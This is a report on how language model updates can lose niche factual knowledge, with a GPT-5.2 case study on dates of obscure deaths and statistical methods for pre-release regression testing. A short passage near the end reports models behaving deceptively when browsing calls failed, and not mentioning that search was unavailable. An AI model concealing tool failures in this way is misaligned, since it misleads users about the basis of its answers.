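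Abstention can't explain the drops in DeepSeek's and Meta's scores. V3.2 Exp answered as many questions as the original V3 but scored 2.7 points lower on correct answers, too large a difference to attribute to the choice of questions. Between those releases, DeepSeek refreshed the V3 base for V3.1, which may have overwritten facts or made them harder to recall. The later post-training could also have done this. Llama 3.3 answered more questions than Llama 3.1 and got fewer right, but the drop is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

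The final V3.2 then scored 33.5% with reasoning, above any earlier DeepSeek model in the table. Without reasoning, it was still 1.2 points below the original V3, a gap that may be due to chance. V3.2 may have become better at using reasoning to recall facts already in its weights, in which case the recovery would be more like the difference between GPT-5.2's effort settings than like relearning. But DeepSeek could also have trained it on more text containing the relevant facts, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

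Developers can also make a model more cautious with almost no loss of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google says is based on Gemini 3 Pro, left 22% of the questions without a full answer, up from 4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 22% of all questions, while correct answers fell by only 0.7 percentage points, so the model could have answered hardly any of the extra questions it declined correctly.

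Reasoning training has inconsistent effects on how often models decline to answer. OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they couldn't answer. *AbstentionBench*, which tests models on questions that have no definite answer, found that fine-tuning for reasoning often makes models worse at declining such questions.

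### Scores for particular fields

An overall score is a poor guide to a model's knowledge of medicine or law. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

The field scores that Artificial Analysis displays are not much help for tracking losses, because it scales them from the worst model in each field to the best. A version's law score can therefore fall because a competitor improved, even if its own answers stay the same. The scores are also net of wrong answers, so they change when a version becomes more or less cautious about answering.

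Changes within a single topic are even harder to detect. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, an average of 143 each. For a model that gets about 40% right, accuracy on one topic would have to fall by about 11 percentage points before chance in the choice of questions became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the versions question by question would make a smaller drop detectable. The 600 published questions include only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using them to judge individual fields.

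### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a study of how ChatGPT's behaviour was changing over time. Critics replied that its behaviour had changed, not its ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou says it is very difficult to tell whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is getting better or worse in general. OpenAI said that GPT-4 did better on its internal tests, but had not published results for every update.

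Under the critics' distinction, GLM-5's lower accuracy counts as a change in behaviour if the model would give the same answers as GLM-4.7 when told to guess.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study testing it appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. A published comparison of two versions may therefore reach readers after the developer has replaced both.

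In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how long findings about LLMs stay true. They took 50 widely cited claims, repeated the tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They counted a claim as expired if the fitted effect had shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size. Of the claims, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. Most had expired or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication.

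One expired finding is that models invent references. In 2023, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely make references up. Models still have trouble with reversed questions and still invent answers in niche fields, though less than before. A claim can also count as expired based on the trend across eight developers even if the effect is still strong in some models.

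## A case followed closely: GPT-5.2 and the dates of obscure deaths

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, about a month after GPT-5.1. Its declared knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training data is supposed to run, is 31 August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*), eleven months later than the cutoff for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But when outsiders asked GPT-5.2 when little-known people had died, it was right only about half as often as GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 then regained some of the lost accuracy. This is the closest any public record comes to showing a commercial product line lose niche knowledge and regain it.

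### The test

A date of death is useful for this purpose because nobody can know it in advance, it has one correct value, and it is easy to look up. *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff* (Mazur, 2023) used celebrities' deaths to find out what OpenAI meant by an April 2023 cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo. Little-known people make the test harder because an obituary and a line in an encyclopedia may be the only written records of their deaths.

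In January 2026 the researcher Daniel Paleka posted a graph in a forum thread about how often developers replace their base models. He had asked several OpenAI models when obscure people died and plotted the share of correct answers by month of death. After the release of GPT-5.5 (system card dated 23 April 2026), the forum user bhalstead ran the same kind of test on models up to GPT-5.5, published the code and credited Paleka with the idea. The *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*, a page of links on gwern.net, lists the later test under bhalstead's name.

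Paleka and bhalstead both published their results as graphs, so the available figures are forum readers' estimates from the curves. On Paleka's graph, accuracy roughly halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. On bhalstead's, GPT-5.2 fell from about 50% to under 10% and stayed there for deaths spanning about half a year. Another reader placed its weakest stretch between mid-2024 and mid-2025, well before the declared cutoff, and noticed that it also did worse than the other models on deaths in 2022 and 2023. GPT-5.4 had a peak in early 2025 that GPT-5.3 lacked.

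Models from the GPT-4 generation often did better than the GPT-5 models. One reader thought this unsurprising, because developers put little effort into making models memorise slightly obscure facts.

The loss does seem to be confined to a niche, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on AA-Omniscience without reasoning.

### Reading a model's ancestry from what it knows

Paleka ran the test to find out which models share a base. A base model whose training text ends in October 2023 will have low accuracy on deaths from the last weeks before that, because people had not yet written much about them. If the developer later adds a smaller amount of newer text in mid-training, accuracy rises again for deaths in the following months. This leaves a dip around the date where the two sets of text meet, and every model built on the same updated base should show the dip at the same date.

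According to the forum discussion, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all have such a dip in late 2023, about when GPT-4o's knowledge ends. Paleka concluded that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably use GPT-4o's base, or its training data, with newer text added. GPT-5.2 has no dip there, which suggested to him that it was something different. One participant objected that GPT-4.1 is a more plausible ancestor than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was built to handle sound and images directly and GPT-5 was not.

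A separate test, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), gives the idea some support. It has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2. On its online leaderboard, GPT-4o's average falls from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November. GPT-5 averages 1.76 for 2023 as a whole but only 1.34 for that December, and is back at 1.80 by April 2024. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro have no dip in December, so GPT-5's dip isn't just a matter of harder questions that month. With about 30 questions a month, it could still be chance, but a shared base would produce a dip at about that point. The leaderboard has no results for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

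In the same data, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on widely reported news, with 1.77 against 1.57 for 2022. So if GPT-4o was better at dating obscure deaths, its advantage was limited to facts that got little coverage.

Matching curves are better evidence that two models learned from the same text than different curves are that they didn't. Two unrelated models are unlikely to have the same dip in the same month unless their developers used the same web data. But one base model can produce quite different curves after different post-training. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528, for example, both come from the V3 base. V3-0324 averages 1.31 for events in 2022 and only 0.89 for the first half of 2024, while R1-0528, which reasons before it answers, scores 1.51 and 1.49 for the same periods.

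### One model, several cutoffs

Developers usually declare a single cutoff date. To find where a model's knowledge actually changes, Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series of scores $y_1,\dots,y_n$ into segments. In its usual form for changes in an average, it chooses the number $m$ and positions $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$ of the breaks to minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\;\sum_{t=\tau_i+1}^{\tau_{i+1}}\left(y_t-\bar y_i\right)^2+\beta m,$$

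where $\tau_0=0$, $\tau_{m+1}=n$ and $\bar y_i$ is the average score in segment $i$. Another break always improves the fit, so the penalty $\beta$ makes sure that the algorithm adds one only where the improvement is large.

Many models have two breaks. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It declined 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in those three periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its knowledge of the middle period may come from a later, more limited round of training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has a single break in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

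The early break in Claude Sonnet 4 reveals little about that model's training, because other models share it. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Meta, Amazon, Google and Moonshot, have a break in the same two weeks of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all ended their main training data then. More likely, the questions became harder at that point, or the public web data that all the companies use became thinner.

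*Dated Data* (2024) showed that a model's effective cutoff can also differ from its declared date and vary by source. One cause is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. For example, a 2024 collection may contain mostly the 2019 version of an article.

The dates given for the end of GPT-5.5's knowledge span about a year and a half. Its declared cutoff is 1 December 2025. On a forum, a reader of bhalstead's graph estimated that its knowledge stops around the end of 2024. Grounding Page's *The knowledge gap of AI models* (2026), a small test by a company that sells a remedy for outdated answers, put the date at June or July 2025. In *Stealth Model Swap*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reports that the model's own answer was June 2024.

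### Why GPT-5.2 did worse

Four explanations came up in the forum discussion, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Deaths it should affect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model that learned fewer of these facts | Any period, with peaks and dips in new places | The base model already fails before post-training |
| Faulty mid-training | Mainly recent deaths, covered by the newer text | Accuracy drops, or fails to rise, during mid-training |
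| More abstention | Those the model is least sure of | Accuracy returns when the prompt asks for a best guess |
| The model answers as if it were still 2024 | Only deaths after about mid-2024 | Accuracy returns when the prompt gives today's date and states that the person has died |

The first critic of Paleka's graph argued that OpenAI would have noticed such a large loss of knowledge, so GPT-5.2 was probably just more willing to say that it didn't know. Paleka replied with a second graph showing how often each model guessed on the same questions. He thought guessing had fallen far too little to explain the drop.

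A short calculation shows how much it would have had to fall. Suppose the old model answers a share $g$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of all questions right, so that $a/g$ of its answers are correct. The new model knows the same facts but declines an extra share $\Delta$. If the answers it now withholds are no better than average, it loses at most $\Delta\,a/g$ correct ones. Halving accuracy means losing $a/2$, so

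$$\Delta\,\frac{a}{g}\ge\frac{a}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta\ge\frac{g}{2}.$$

If abstention were the whole explanation, the model would have to guess at most half as often as before, and even less often if it mainly declined the questions it is worst at. If guessing fell by much less than that, abstention is at most part of the explanation.

Counting refusals would miss a model that answers as if it were still 2024. If asked for the death date of someone who died in 2025, it may wrongly reply that the person is alive instead of saying that it doesn't know. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked when the boxer George Foreman died, might say that he is still alive as of 2025. The forum participant who proposed this explanation compared the behavior to that of Gemini 3 Pro, which insisted that it could not be 2026 and treated events from that year as fiction.

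Grounding Page's results fit this idea. Every model it tested except GPT-5.5 failed its question about the pope elected in May 2025. The models that failed included GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which have declared cutoffs of August 2025. Few events produce more text than the election of a pope. If GPT-5.4 can date obscure deaths from early 2025, its training text must include that year, so its wrong answer about the pope looks like a failure to use what it learned. But Grounding Page asked only one question per event and says that single runs can shift a model's apparent cutoff by two or three months. It also did not list GPT-5.2.

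A model's statement of its own cutoff is poor evidence either way. A reply in *Stealth Model Swap* points out that the June 2024 date could be invented or come from hidden instructions. Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its knowledge drops. Being wrong about its cutoff could well affect how a model answers questions about recent events, but it can't explain why GPT-5.2 was also worse on deaths in 2022 and 2023.

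A new base model could explain that. The missing dip in late 2023 points to one, and OpenAI denies in a regulatory filing that GPT-5.2 is a modification of an earlier model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, announced that GPT-5.2 was "built on new architecture" and trained on GPT-5.1's dataset. The announcement is marketing and deserves limited trust, and "architecture" can mean many things. If it is accurate, though, the pages about older deaths were probably still in the training data, and the new base either learned fewer of them, perhaps because the data mixture had changed, or had more trouble recalling them.

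Faulty mid-training is consistent with the slump between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and forum readers connected it with press reports about OpenAI's internal projects. According to those reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed in detail, the company had found bugs in pretraining and was fixing them in models code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic. Some readers matched Shallotpeat to GPT-5.2 and Garlic to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Others thought both were steps towards GPT-5.5. The reports don't show which model had which problem, or whether GPT-5.2 had a new base model.

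Less text exists about recent deaths, which explains part of the decline towards the cutoff. This effect should be small for people who died more than a year before the training data ends.

A combination of these explanations fits the evidence better than any one alone. A new base model would account for the changed curve and the weaker results on older deaths, and either poor mid-training or a tendency to answer as if it were still 2024 could have further worsened the results on recent deaths. GPT-5.4's recovery doesn't show which of those two was responsible, because OpenAI may have repeated the mid-training with better data or changed the post-training so that the model could use what it had already learned. Nobody has published a name-by-name comparison, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 regained knowledge of the same deaths that GPT-5.2 had missed.

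### What OpenAI could publish

A single obscure test can establish that something changed. Suppose a tester asks about 100 people and accuracy falls from 40% to 20% between versions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tries. The test doesn't need to represent knowledge in general to establish a change. Its obscurity helps, because OpenAI is unlikely to have trained its models for it.

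Outsiders cannot identify the cause from lower accuracy alone, since all four explanations predict it and they see only the finished model. Unequal reasoning settings could also create or hide a gap in accuracy, as with the AA-Omniscience scores.

OpenAI could settle much of this without releasing any weights. It could state which base model each version uses and the cutoff date of the text used in each training stage. It could also run bhalstead's questions on copies of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 saved after pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and publish the answers for each name. If GPT-5.2's base model could complete sentences stating these dates, the problem arose in later training or in recall. Otherwise, OpenAI could search the training text for the obituaries to see whether they were missing or the model had failed to learn them.

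Outsiders can already do this kind of work on open models. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the *Dated Data* team used Olmo, whose training data is public, to compare a model's knowledge with its training text.

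## How a developer can test for lost knowledge in a narrow field before release

OpenAI could have found GPT-5.2's trouble with obscure deaths before release, because it had both the old and new versions and could ask them the same questions. Developers describe the tests they ran in a system card or model card, which they publish with most releases. Recent cards include some factual tests, but none that would reveal a loss in a field that small.

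### What developers report now

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives error rates on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. A second language model with web access checked each answer for mistakes. GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, its error rate was below 1% in each of five fields: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events.

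This result is compatible with the drop that outsiders found. In a sample of typical prompts, a rare topic counts only in proportion to how often people ask about it. If one prompt in 10,000 asks when a little-known person died, a fall in accuracy from 40% to 20% on those prompts raises the overall error rate by 0.002 percentage points. The card also compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 on MMLU in 14 languages. No score moved by more than 0.7 points, but the test covers the same widely taught exam subjects in every language.

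OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a collection of old failures contains few questions that the old version got right, so it can show corrected errors but hardly any lost knowledge. Users also flag only the mistakes they notice, and few would notice if a model named the wrong lighthouse keeper. OpenAI does test for regressions in safety by rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules) from previous testing periods.

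Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test that is closer to what a developer needs to detect lost knowledge. Anthropic put the public AA-Omniscience questions to Mythos 5.1 without search and counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The card does not give results by topic, and the public questions would be too few to support them.

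Google's model cards compare a new version with the last one on many tests, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has no separate test of facts answered from memory. It warns that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains and only to January 2025 in others, without naming the domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the warning. Google DeepMind (2025) compared the parametric knowledge of an earlier pair of models, but only by total accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, which rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

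Even overall scores can change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch post. The post first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later, and as 4.2% again by the next evening. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model snapshot, the software around it and the run.

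Astra was ahead in every version of the post, but the revisions moved each figure by two to three points, and a loss of knowledge in a narrow field may be no larger than that. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out a margin of error. The launch post also lists each model's best score at any reasoning effort. These scores are unsuitable for comparing what two versions know, because extra reasoning can make up for weaker recall.

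### Choosing the questions

The people who work in a field should decide what the test covers. For lighthouses, these might be maritime historians, archivists and heritage officers. They know which facts they look up (keepers, builders, dates of first lighting), which registers they trust and which mistakes would cause trouble. A developer's own staff would probably pick better-known facts.

The developer then draws facts at random from those registers, because hand-picking favours famous and unusual facts. As in SimpleQA, each question needs one lasting answer that a second person has confirmed independently. If the correct answer changed between the two versions' knowledge cutoffs, the developer has to drop the question, because the new version may be right to answer differently.

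Fields that consist largely of facts about people need extra care. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce personal information, according to both of its cards. A stricter filter in a new version might remove the birth and death dates of minor figures and leave the rest of the field intact.

The next step is to sort the facts by rarity. A developer can count the relevant training documents for each fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and draw equal numbers of facts with fewer than 10 documents, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. It should report results for each group separately, because the model may lose the rarest facts while its average score barely changes. The developer can also compare the counts in the training text of both versions. If a fact had 40 documents in the old text and none in the new, their absence probably explains any loss.

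Using the old version's answers to choose questions can create a false result in either direction. The new version looks better if the tester keeps only the questions the old one missed, and worse if the tester keeps only those it got right. If the old version has a 60% chance of stating a fact and happened to be right when the tester chose the question, an identical copy would still miss it 40% of the time. A developer who wants to concentrate on facts the old version knows should select them with one round of answers, then collect fresh answers from both versions.

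The questions have to stay private. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Google's FACTS benchmark keeps some of its questions in a private set. A developer also has to keep the questions from its own training teams, who will otherwise adjust the training until the score improves. It can use half of the questions to track progress during development and reserve the other half for the release decision. OpenAI trains partly on information that users provide, so an outside tester who types the questions into an ordinary chat account may be giving them to the company.

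A developer can check whether test questions have leaked into the training data by adding some new questions with each release. If a version does much better on the old questions than on equally rare new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

### Putting them to both versions

The tester should give both versions the same prompts, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and record which model answered each prompt. When safety filters stop Claude Fable 5.1 from answering a biology or cybersecurity request, the service can pass the request to an older model. Anthropic used Opus 5 for blocked biology requests in its own tests. Someone testing knowledge of obscure bacteria could therefore get the older model's answers without realising it.

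A developer needs to ask the model about each fact in several wordings, including a reversed question, and to try each wording several times. The developer can then average the results into one score per fact.

Strict rules about answer format can change how often a model abstains. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 questions about charts it had removed. When the prompt had a strict rule, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 34.3% of the time. With looser instructions, the rates were 54% for GPT-5.2 and 34.1% for GPT-5.1. A test that demands a bare year could therefore make a version look more knowledgeable or more careless than it is. It is better to allow free answers, including "I don't know", and then repeat the whole test with a prompt that asks for a best guess.

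The tester should record right, wrong and unanswered separately for each version. Here is an invented result for 800 facts:

| | New version right | New version wrong | New version unanswered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 240 | 50 | 30 | 320 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 250 | 70 | 350 |
| Old version unanswered | 18 | 40 | 72 | 130 |
| Total | 288 | 340 | 172 | 800 |

Accuracy has fallen from 40% to 36%. The new version lost 80 correct answers and gained 48. It gave no answer in 30 of the 80 losses. Some or all of those 30 may be abstention rather than lost knowledge, and the run with the guessing prompt will show how many.

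A language model can grade the answers without being told which version gave each one, but graders make mistakes. When OpenAI investigated a drop in one of GPT-5.2 Instant's safety scores, it traced some of the errors to the grader. Only 128 facts changed in this example, so a person can read all of those answers. They should check the gains as carefully as the losses, because correcting only the losses would make the new version look better than it is.

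Finally, the developer asks both versions the same questions with search turned on. Comparing these answers shows how much of the knowledge lost from the weights, which the first comparison measured, still affects users who have search.

### Finding the cause

To narrow down what happened to each lost fact, the developer can let the model reason for longer, give it the opening of the source page to see whether it supplies the missing name, and ask it to choose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

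| What the new version does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly when told to guess | It abstains |
| Guesses wrongly, but is right after longer reasoning or when it completes the source page | It stores the fact but can't readily recall it |
| Fails on all of these, though an earlier snapshot completed the source page | Later training overwrote the fact |
| Fails on all of these, and so did every earlier snapshot | Its base model never learned the fact |

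With two options, guessing gives the right answer half the time, so if a share $a$ of the choices is correct, the share of facts the model recognises is about $2a-1$. If the model picks the right name for 40 of the 50 facts it now gets wrong, it recognises about 60% of them, or 30 facts, although the test doesn't show which 30. Testing each fact with several different wrong names makes the result for that fact more reliable. The wrong names should come from other lighthouses on the same coast, or the model could reject them because they sound out of place.

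The last two rows of the table depend on snapshots from earlier in training, which developers have. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points during training, although it reports most of its results only for the final ones. Running the test on snapshots taken after pretraining, mid-training and each stage of post-training shows where the score fell. The best test for this purpose is having the model complete the source page, since a base model can do this before it has learned to answer questions.

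A developer with 64 snapshots whose score fell between the first and the last can test the middle one, keep the half that contains the fall, and repeat. Six tests are enough to narrow the fall to the interval between two consecutive snapshots. This assumes that the score falls once and stays down, but Palit and colleagues saw facts become inaccessible and then return within a single training run, so the developer should also test a few snapshots on either side of that interval.

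A developer can also compare snapshots of the old and new base models taken after the same amount of pretraining. This can reveal a problem while the data mixture is still fairly easy to change. The new model has to be the full-size one, because a small trial model may be unable to learn the field from any mixture.

### How many questions the test needs

Facts on which both versions do equally well, or equally badly, don't show which version knows more. Only the changed answers do. Let $b$ be the number of lost answers and $c$ the number of gained ones. If the update made no difference to overall accuracy, each changed answer was as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

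$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example, $z=(80-48)/\sqrt{128}\approx2.83$, and chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero in about 1 in 200 tests. The estimated fall is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.8.

When only a few answers change, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is safer. With eleven changed answers, a split at least as uneven as nine losses and two gains occurs by chance 6.5% of the time, so it may not mean the model has lost knowledge.

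Now let $\psi$ be the share of answers that change in either direction and $\delta$ the fall in accuracy that the developer wants to detect. The number of questions needed for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) is

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the new version loses the answers to 10% of the questions and gains the answers to 6%, then $\psi=0.16$ and $\delta=0.04$, and the test needs about 780 questions. It matters that both versions answer the same questions, because with a different set for each, the developer would need about 2,300 questions per version to detect the same fall from 40% to 36%.

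Smaller tests reliably detect only larger falls. AA-Omniscience's original set has an average of 143 questions per topic. At the same flip rate, a test of that size can reliably detect a fall of about 9 points, but it would miss a 4-point fall nearly four times out of five. A small test that finds no significant fall is therefore very weak evidence that the model has kept its knowledge of the field.

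A better rule is to decide in advance how large a fall is acceptable, and to release the model only if the confidence interval excludes a larger fall. If the limit is 4 points and 16% of answers change, the test needs about 785 questions to give a version that is really no worse overall an 80% chance of passing.

The calculation treats the questions as independent, but four questions about one lighthouse may all depend on the same web page. With $m$ questions per subject and a correlation $\rho$ between their changes, $n$ questions carry only as much information as

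$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For four questions per lighthouse and a correlation of 0.3, 780 questions are worth about 410. It is usually better to ask about more lighthouses than to ask more about each. Different wordings of one question count as a single question, however many there are.

McNemar's test needs one verdict per fact, for instance whether more than half of the attempts were right. A tester who prefers to keep the averaged scores can take the difference $d_i$ between the new and old score for each fact and calculate

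$$z=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ is its standard deviation across facts. A negative value now means a fall. Repeated attempts help here because they reduce the random part of $s_d$. For a fact that both versions state 60% of the time, the variance of the difference is 0.48 with one attempt each and 0.06 with eight.

Both tests detect only a net change, so the developer should also report the negative flip rate, which is 80/320, or 25%, in the example. To estimate how much of this is noise, the developer can run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. If 15% of the old version's correct answers become wrong in the second run, most of the 25% is not lost knowledge.

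### Testing many fields at once

A developer that tests 42 topics at the 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is 88% if the topics are independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A fall in a topic's score then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0012. This makes false alarms rare, but detecting a 4-point fall takes about 1,660 questions per topic instead of 780.

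The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics to 5%. The developer sorts the 42 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{42}\times0.05,$$

and flags the first $k$ topics. If the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.003, 0.012 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05, the limits for the first five are about 0.0012, 0.0024, 0.0036, 0.0048 and 0.006. The procedure flags three topics, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first.

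For a developer with questions to spare, the most practical option is probably to retest only the flagged topics with new questions. If the first round produced two false alarms, an average of only 0.1 would be flagged again. Real falls will often look smaller in the second round, because a topic is more likely to be flagged in the first when chance has exaggerated its fall. The published figure should therefore come from the second round.

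None of this is necessary for a single field that the developer named before it saw any results.

### Is it worth the cost?

The computing for this test is cheap. Asking two versions about 780 facts in four wordings, with eight attempts each, takes about 50,000 answers, or 100,000 if the test uses both the ordinary and the guessing prompt. At 500 tokens per answer, the larger test produces 50 million tokens. At the output prices Google DeepMind lists, it would cost about $190 on Gemini 3.7 Flash and $600 on GPT-5.6 Terra. Long reasoning, search and grading could multiply the bill several times, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

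People's time costs more. If writing and checking a question takes half an hour, 780 questions take 390 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. A language model can draft the questions, as GPT-5 did for AA-Omniscience, but people still have to check them against the source. The developer can also spread the cost over many releases by reusing the questions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for four successive Flash versions, 3.5 to 3.8, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026.

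A developer can't write 780 questions for every narrow field, so it has to choose which fields to test. It knows which sources it dropped, filtered more strictly or gave less weight, and can start with the fields that depend on them. It can then add fields where mistakes do the most harm, and test a random sample of the remaining fields to get an idea of what it has missed. If 30 fields drawn at random show no large fall, and the test is big enough to detect one, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten of the remaining fields has such a fall. Professional bodies could also run their own private tests on preview versions.

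Outsiders can't check the quality of private questions, so they may not trust them. A developer could have an independent body hold the questions, and could publish each set after retiring it.

### Does search make stored facts unimportant?

The strongest argument against this work is that assistants can now look things up. OpenAI's error rates below 1% with browsing and the nearly perfect SimpleQA scores of models that search both support that view. An answer found by searching can also be more recent than anything in the weights, and it comes with a source the user can check. If someone asks who the first lighthouse keeper at Hallin Point was, and a page with the answer is online, it hardly matters whether the weights contain the name.

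That covers only some uses of models. Many programs call a model without search, to save time or money or because the data is confidential. Search also depends on the page still being online, and once the page is gone, the fact may remain only in an old model's weights. OpenAI's five fields are broad, so the low error rates don't show how well browsing works for obscure subjects.

A model must also decide whether to search and what to search for. If it is confident that the keeper was Thomas Pascoe, it may not search. In a longer task, such as sorting a box of undated letters, the model may need stored knowledge to recognize that a signature belongs to a lighthouse keeper, and no user would think to ask it to look up the name.

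Search tools also break. OpenAI gave models questions that needed browsing but made every call to the browsing tool return an error. It rated GPT-5.2's behaviour as deceptive in 9.1% of cases and GPT-5.1's in 9.4%. Newer models handle this better. In a similar test for Astra's card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that search was unavailable.

So search probably makes the loss harmless for simple questions that a lasting web page answers, but helps much less with other uses. A developer only needs to check the field in question, by testing both versions with search. If the loss disappears, it matters only to people who use the model without search, and the developer can find out how many people do.

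### When a version fails

Retraining is the most thorough response, and the work it takes depends on the cause. If the model declines to answer too readily or can't recall facts it has stored, changes to post-training may be enough. If it no longer stores them, or never did, the developer has to put the field's pages back into the training text. A fault in the base model is far more likely to delay a release, because training a base model takes much longer than post-training. After any repair, the developer needs new questions for that field and should retest related fields in case the repair damaged the model's knowledge of them.

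Supplying documents is faster. The developer or a customer can give the model a register of lighthouses to consult, without changing its weights. This works well for a company that uses the model in one field, but does little for people who ask a general assistant an occasional question, unless the assistant consults the register when it needs to.

The developer can also keep the old version available, as an option for users or as a fallback for questions on that subject. The developer must then pay to run two models, and people using the old one don't get later improvements, including safety improvements. For instance, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. For most fields, keeping the old version makes sense as a temporary measure while the developer prepares a fix.

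The least a developer can do is disclose the loss. Cards already disclose declines in other abilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.7 points lower than 3.6 Flash on reading charts. A useful entry for lost knowledge would name the field, the two versions and their settings. It would also give the number of questions, the answers lost and gained, the abstentions, and the results with search. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. The change log in Astra's card partly does this. It gives the date of a correction to the health scores and attributes the correction to a misconfigured test.

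The main rules for the most capable models don't appear to require any of this. Anthropic's compliance framework for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with systemic risks, a category meant for large-scale harm, which doesn't include forgetting niche facts. The EU's training-data summary may reveal that a version derives from an earlier model, but it doesn't compare the two models' knowledge. For now, a developer that finds such a loss can decide whether to disclose it.
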